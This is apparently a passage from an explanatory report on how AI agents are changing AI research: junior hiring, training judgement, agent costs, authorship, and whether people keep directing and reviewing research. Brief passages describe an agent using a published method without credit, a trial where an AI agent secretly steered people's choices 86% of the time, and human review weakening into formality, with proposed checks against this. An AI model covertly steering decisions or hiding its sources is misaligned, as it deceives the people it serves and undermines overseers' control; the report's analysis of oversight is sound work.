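Evidence from other industries suggests that employers respond to AI by hiring fewer people before they dismiss anyone. Anthropic interviewed people at 58 of its US business customers, and two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI. Only two described someone losing a job because the company eliminated the position (Neely, 2026, *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*). The researchers chose the companies for variety, not to represent the economy (Faisal, 2026, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*).

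One of those companies cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after it assigned an agent to check documents against its approval rules. This suggests that review is not a safe job for people. Checking a research finding depends much less on fixed rules, but some parts of it are just as easy to hand over, such as confirming that two groups of models were trained on the same texts.

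AI has had little visible effect on jobs in the wider US economy. A March 2026 paper by Anthropic's economists found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, but tentative signs of slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25, TechInformed reports. By July, McCrory still saw no significant effect on the labour market as a whole, according to Fortune (2026). AI researchers are too few for such statistics to show changes in their employment.

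No AI company seems to have published yearly figures for how many researchers it employs at each level of seniority, which would show directly whether companies are employing fewer junior researchers. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* offers a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings and a database that includes staff numbers. These could show whether junior research postings are disappearing, but not how many people the companies hired or what happened to graduates they would once have taken on.

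### Learning judgement without the implementation

In the old division of labour, the junior spent 75 hours producing code and results that the company needed, and learned from the work at no extra cost. Once agents produce the code, a company that wants people to have that experience must pay for it separately. Neely describes a company that decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could query its databases with AI. Juniors had learned what to question in the results by writing and defending such queries themselves.

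A company has little incentive to pay for this kind of training, since a trained researcher can leave for a competitor. The training also takes years. If a beginner needs five years to develop good judgement, someone hired in late 2026 will have it in late 2031. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so a manager who expects it to meet that target has little reason to start training a person now.

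If companies miss the target, the shortage of experienced researchers will take years to appear. Suppose a field has 1,000 experienced researchers, 50 of them leave each year, and 50 beginners replace them after five years of training. If companies cut their intake of beginners by two thirds, the number of experienced researchers stays the same for five years. After that, only about 17 people replace the 50 who leave each year, so the field loses about 3% of its experienced researchers annually. Hiring more beginners at that point wouldn't help for another five years.

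In an earlier study of its engineers, when Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were its most capable models, Anthropic asked how people would maintain their technical expertise. Its staff may have little time to practise skills that agents have taken over. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an employee on the "eternal pressure at Anthropic to move as fast as possible". A newcomer who wanted to write the text-sorting program by hand to learn from it would have to resist that pressure.

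The reply is that agents let beginners run whole projects much sooner. If a project takes 50 hours of human time instead of 100, a beginner who works 2,000 hours a year can finish 40 projects instead of 20. More importantly, the beginner can choose the question for each project and find out whether it was a good choice. A junior who spends years building other people's experiments gets very little practice at choosing questions.

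Korinek (2025), in *AI Agents for Economic Research*, advises economists to treat agents as a professor would treat a team of research assistants, by planning their work, overseeing it and vetting the results in detail. Beginners who follow this advice get valuable practice in supervising research, but professors can usually vet an assistant's work because they once did that work themselves, and beginners start without that experience.

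#### What the evidence from 2026 shows

In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, novices at least partly succeeded in 77% of their sessions, against 91–92% for people at intermediate level or above. The gap was wider in sessions that hit trouble, at 60% against about 80%. Most of the benefit of expertise came with a working knowledge of the subject, so a fairly short apprenticeship might be enough to teach someone to direct an agent usefully. But the study measured whether people got what they wanted, not whether they learned anything.

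It also shows that users are doing less of the kind of work programmers have traditionally learned from. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions devoted mainly to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Some of this drop reflects a change in what people use Claude Code for, and agents may still fix as many bugs as before while working on other tasks. In that case, users no longer have to work out what caused the bugs.

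Randomised trials support small parts of both arguments. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, developers learned less when they used AI. In Anthropic's trial, social scientists given an agent started more projects but hadn't produced more papers. Not all of the social scientists were beginners, and an unfinished project teaches a researcher less than a finished one about whether the question was worth asking.

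No published study has followed new AI researchers for long enough to compare the two ways of learning. The outcome probably depends on whether the group includes an experienced colleague who questions the beginner's work. A beginner who runs 40 projects and has to answer hard questions about each one may well learn faster than juniors did before. Without that colleague, the beginner could repeat the same mistake in every project without noticing.

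### What heavy use of agents costs

In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 a year, twice the cost of a full-time researcher at $150 an hour. For the researcher at the 90th percentile, it comes to $5.75 million. Unlike OpenAI, a university working the same way might have to pay list prices.

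This gap opened within a year. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that median Codex use in the company's research department, measured in output tokens, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. The heaviest 1% of daily users across the company ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day. Universities typically apply for grants a year or more before they spend the money, so few could have planned for such an increase.

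In 2025, Korinek worried that access to the best AI would depend on ability to pay, and gave the example of a $200-a-month subscription. A year of that subscription cost $2,400, the same as the median OpenAI researcher's AI use on one day in October at list prices. A subscription may cover more work than the same sum buys at list prices, but probably not the 250 times as much needed to sustain that daily use for a working year.

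Single studies are much more affordable. Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment cost about $18,000, and each agent in the shadow evaluations had $3,000 for model use. A university group could therefore pay for agents on a few well-chosen projects a year, but not to run them constantly on ideas that will mostly fail, as company researchers seem to do.

Cheaper models narrow the gap. Korinek's example is Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot that was about as good as GPT-4 at a hundredth of the price. At that discount, a day that costs $2,400 would cost $24. In Prime Intellect's test, the later Kimi K3 did almost as well as Claude Opus 5 but much worse than Claude Fable 5.

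However, some of the companies' advantages can't be bought. They use their strongest models internally before release, and Anthropic limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research for outside users. They also have far more chips. Pistillo and colleagues cite leading AI researchers' estimate that a company staffed with the world's most brilliant people would probably make less progress than today if it had a hundredth of the computing power. Universities lacked chips long before agents arrived, but the shortage limits them more once an agent can design ten experiments in the time it used to take to design one.

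Unequal access also affects training. If companies hire mostly experienced people, beginners will have to gain experience elsewhere, mainly at universities, where they will have fewer agents to direct and fewer chips to run experiments on. Korinek reports that some people expect agents to narrow the gaps between researchers, because a researcher no longer needs to know how to program, while others expect skilled heavy users to gain the most. OpenAI's figures fit the second expectation better, at least for use, since even inside one company some researchers use agents ten times as much as the median researcher.

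### Who signs the paper

Suppose the researcher in the invented project types one question, whether a small model learns faster if it sees short texts first, and an agent does everything else, including writing the paper. Readers normally assume that the person named as author did the work and will answer for its mistakes. Here the agent did the work, but only the researcher or her employer can answer for it.

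Mathematicians are already arguing about such cases. *Quanta Magazine* reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI by late that month. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

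The Leiden rule makes a person responsible for every result, but that person may get credit for an idea that came from a machine. OpenAI's practice names an organisation that can correct a paper or pay for the damage if it is wrong. But readers can't tell whether an employee had the decisive idea or only ran the system, which matters to the employee's career. Anthropic's practice shows most clearly who did the work, but Claude can't lose its job or its reputation over a mistake.

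OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is an extreme case. Its agents generated 130 billion tokens, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate would take one person roughly 3,500–4,500 years to read full-time. No author could read all of that to vouch for it, but readers can trust the result because a computer checked the proof.

Credit for the same result is in dispute, and changing the names on the paper wouldn't settle it. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (*Live Science*, September 2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's earlier prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced its model. People in a dispute can at least explain where their ideas came from, but an agent's explanation is less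 reliable. Agents also don't always acknowledge their sources. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, GPT-6 Astra used part of a published training method without crediting it.

Responsibility matters more in empirical AI research than it does for a machine-checked proof, because no program can certify that an empirical finding is correct. Somebody has to check, for example, whether the sorter silently discarded the longest texts. Yet Pistillo and colleagues quote one AI company acknowledging that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". A person who signs off on work without fully understanding it can take the blame for a mistake but has done little to prevent it.

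A statement of contributions would be more useful than a list of authors. For the text-order project, it might read: "The researcher chose the question and the 5% standard. Claude designed the experiment, wrote the code, ran it and drafted the paper. The researcher read the sorting program and repeated one run." Readers could then see who had the ideas and how much of the work anyone checked. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose could test whether the person who signs can answer for the result.

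The question also affects who gets hired, because employers and universities treat publications as a sign of ability. If an agent can produce a paper in six days, ten papers are much weaker evidence of a beginner's judgement than they used to be. Employers may then rely more on interviews and recommendations, which would favour people who already have contacts in the field.

### How long people would keep direction and review

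People may continue to set the objective and review the result, or this arrangement could be a stage on the way to full automation. Pistillo and colleagues think it is a stage, because each step that waits for a person holds a company back more as its agents get faster. The companies also expect that an early lead could grow into "a durable lead in AI itself" once models help to build their successors. If so, a company that falls behind for a year may never catch up, and its managers will find it hard to keep a human step that their competitors have dropped.

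People are likely to give up review first, because there can be too much of it to handle. If an incident at Anthropic produced 5,000 alerts and people kept reading 50 a week, they would need 100 weeks to read them all. They could work faster in an emergency, but the company would also be tempted to let agents handle the alerts.

People could also lose control over the direction of research without anyone deciding to give it up. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people advised by an AI agent chose the option it had secretly been told to favour 86% of the time. A company could therefore have a person approve every research plan while agents, in practice, chose the plans.

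But companies compete by doing good research, so delegating the choice of experiments helps only if agents choose well. Suppose a company has chips for 100 experiments a month. If 20 are useful when people choose them but only 10 when agents do, removing the people halves the company's progress. People don't slow the company down as long as they choose experiments fast enough to keep the chips busy.

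#### The case that judgement stays with people

The arrangement may last because agents get little feedback to learn from in open-ended research, where no program can score their attempts. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that success in such research is often unclear, so researchers have to test promising ideas, backtrack and consider unconventional approaches.

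Feedback is even scarcer for the biggest decisions, because a company may train only a few very large models a year and never finds out how the options it rejected would have turned out. Much of what experienced researchers know is also hard to put into words, so agents can't learn it by reading. If nobody can test judgement well, a company can't be sure its agents have acquired it, which is a reason to keep people in charge even after the agents improve.

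But Kapoor and Narayanan themselves think more targeted training or better software around the models might overcome the agents' poor judgement. People also learn judgement from a modest number of examples, so scarce feedback doesn't make it impossible to learn.

The companies may also be writing down more of this knowledge than they used to. At Anthropic, private work in unlogged meetings and direct messages is now "invisible, confusing, and discouraged", according to the study, as quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez. A company that records its discussions, experiments and results for several years could train agents on how its best researchers made decisions and how those decisions turned out, though the records would not include results for experiments that nobody ran.

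#### Keeping authority by choice

A third view is that people will keep authority only if companies or governments decide they should. They could decide this even if agents are better at research. A company's board approves a merger even when its bankers know more about it, because the board is accountable for the outcome. Similarly, people could keep the right to decide whether to start a large training run or release a model, since they will have to live with the consequences.

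Pistillo and colleagues suggest how to make this more than a formality. Companies would publish a list of decisions that only people may authorise, and report every case in which an agent made one anyway. They would also slip flawed proposals in among real ones and count how many the responsible people rejected. As a similar test, American clinical laboratories already have to process samples with known results alongside those of real patients. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval of "certain decisions" as agents take on more research, but it hasn't said which ones.

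Such a rule slows research only slightly at first. If a company makes 20 major decisions a year and each holds up all other work for two days, a year's progress takes 40 days longer, or 11%. But if agents can eventually do a year's work in 73 days, the same 40 days add 55%. A company that keeps the rule while its competitors don't is at a greater disadvantage as agents improve, which is why supporters of this view usually want the rule to apply to everyone.

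The rule also needs people who can use the authority it gives them. The people who will decide in 2036 whether to approve a training run are probably beginners now. If companies have stopped hiring beginners and nobody else trains them, the approvals may become a formality even where the law requires them.

These views reflect a factual disagreement about whether agents can learn to choose research directions as well as the best people do, and whether a company could tell if they had. Competition will keep people in charge if agents can't learn this, because companies that delegate these choices will waste their chips. If agents can, competition will push people out unless a rule stops it, and it is still disputed whether companies and governments would keep to such a rule when it became expensive. A company could also misjudge its agents and hand over these choices too early, since a bad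 research plan can look convincing for months before the results come in.
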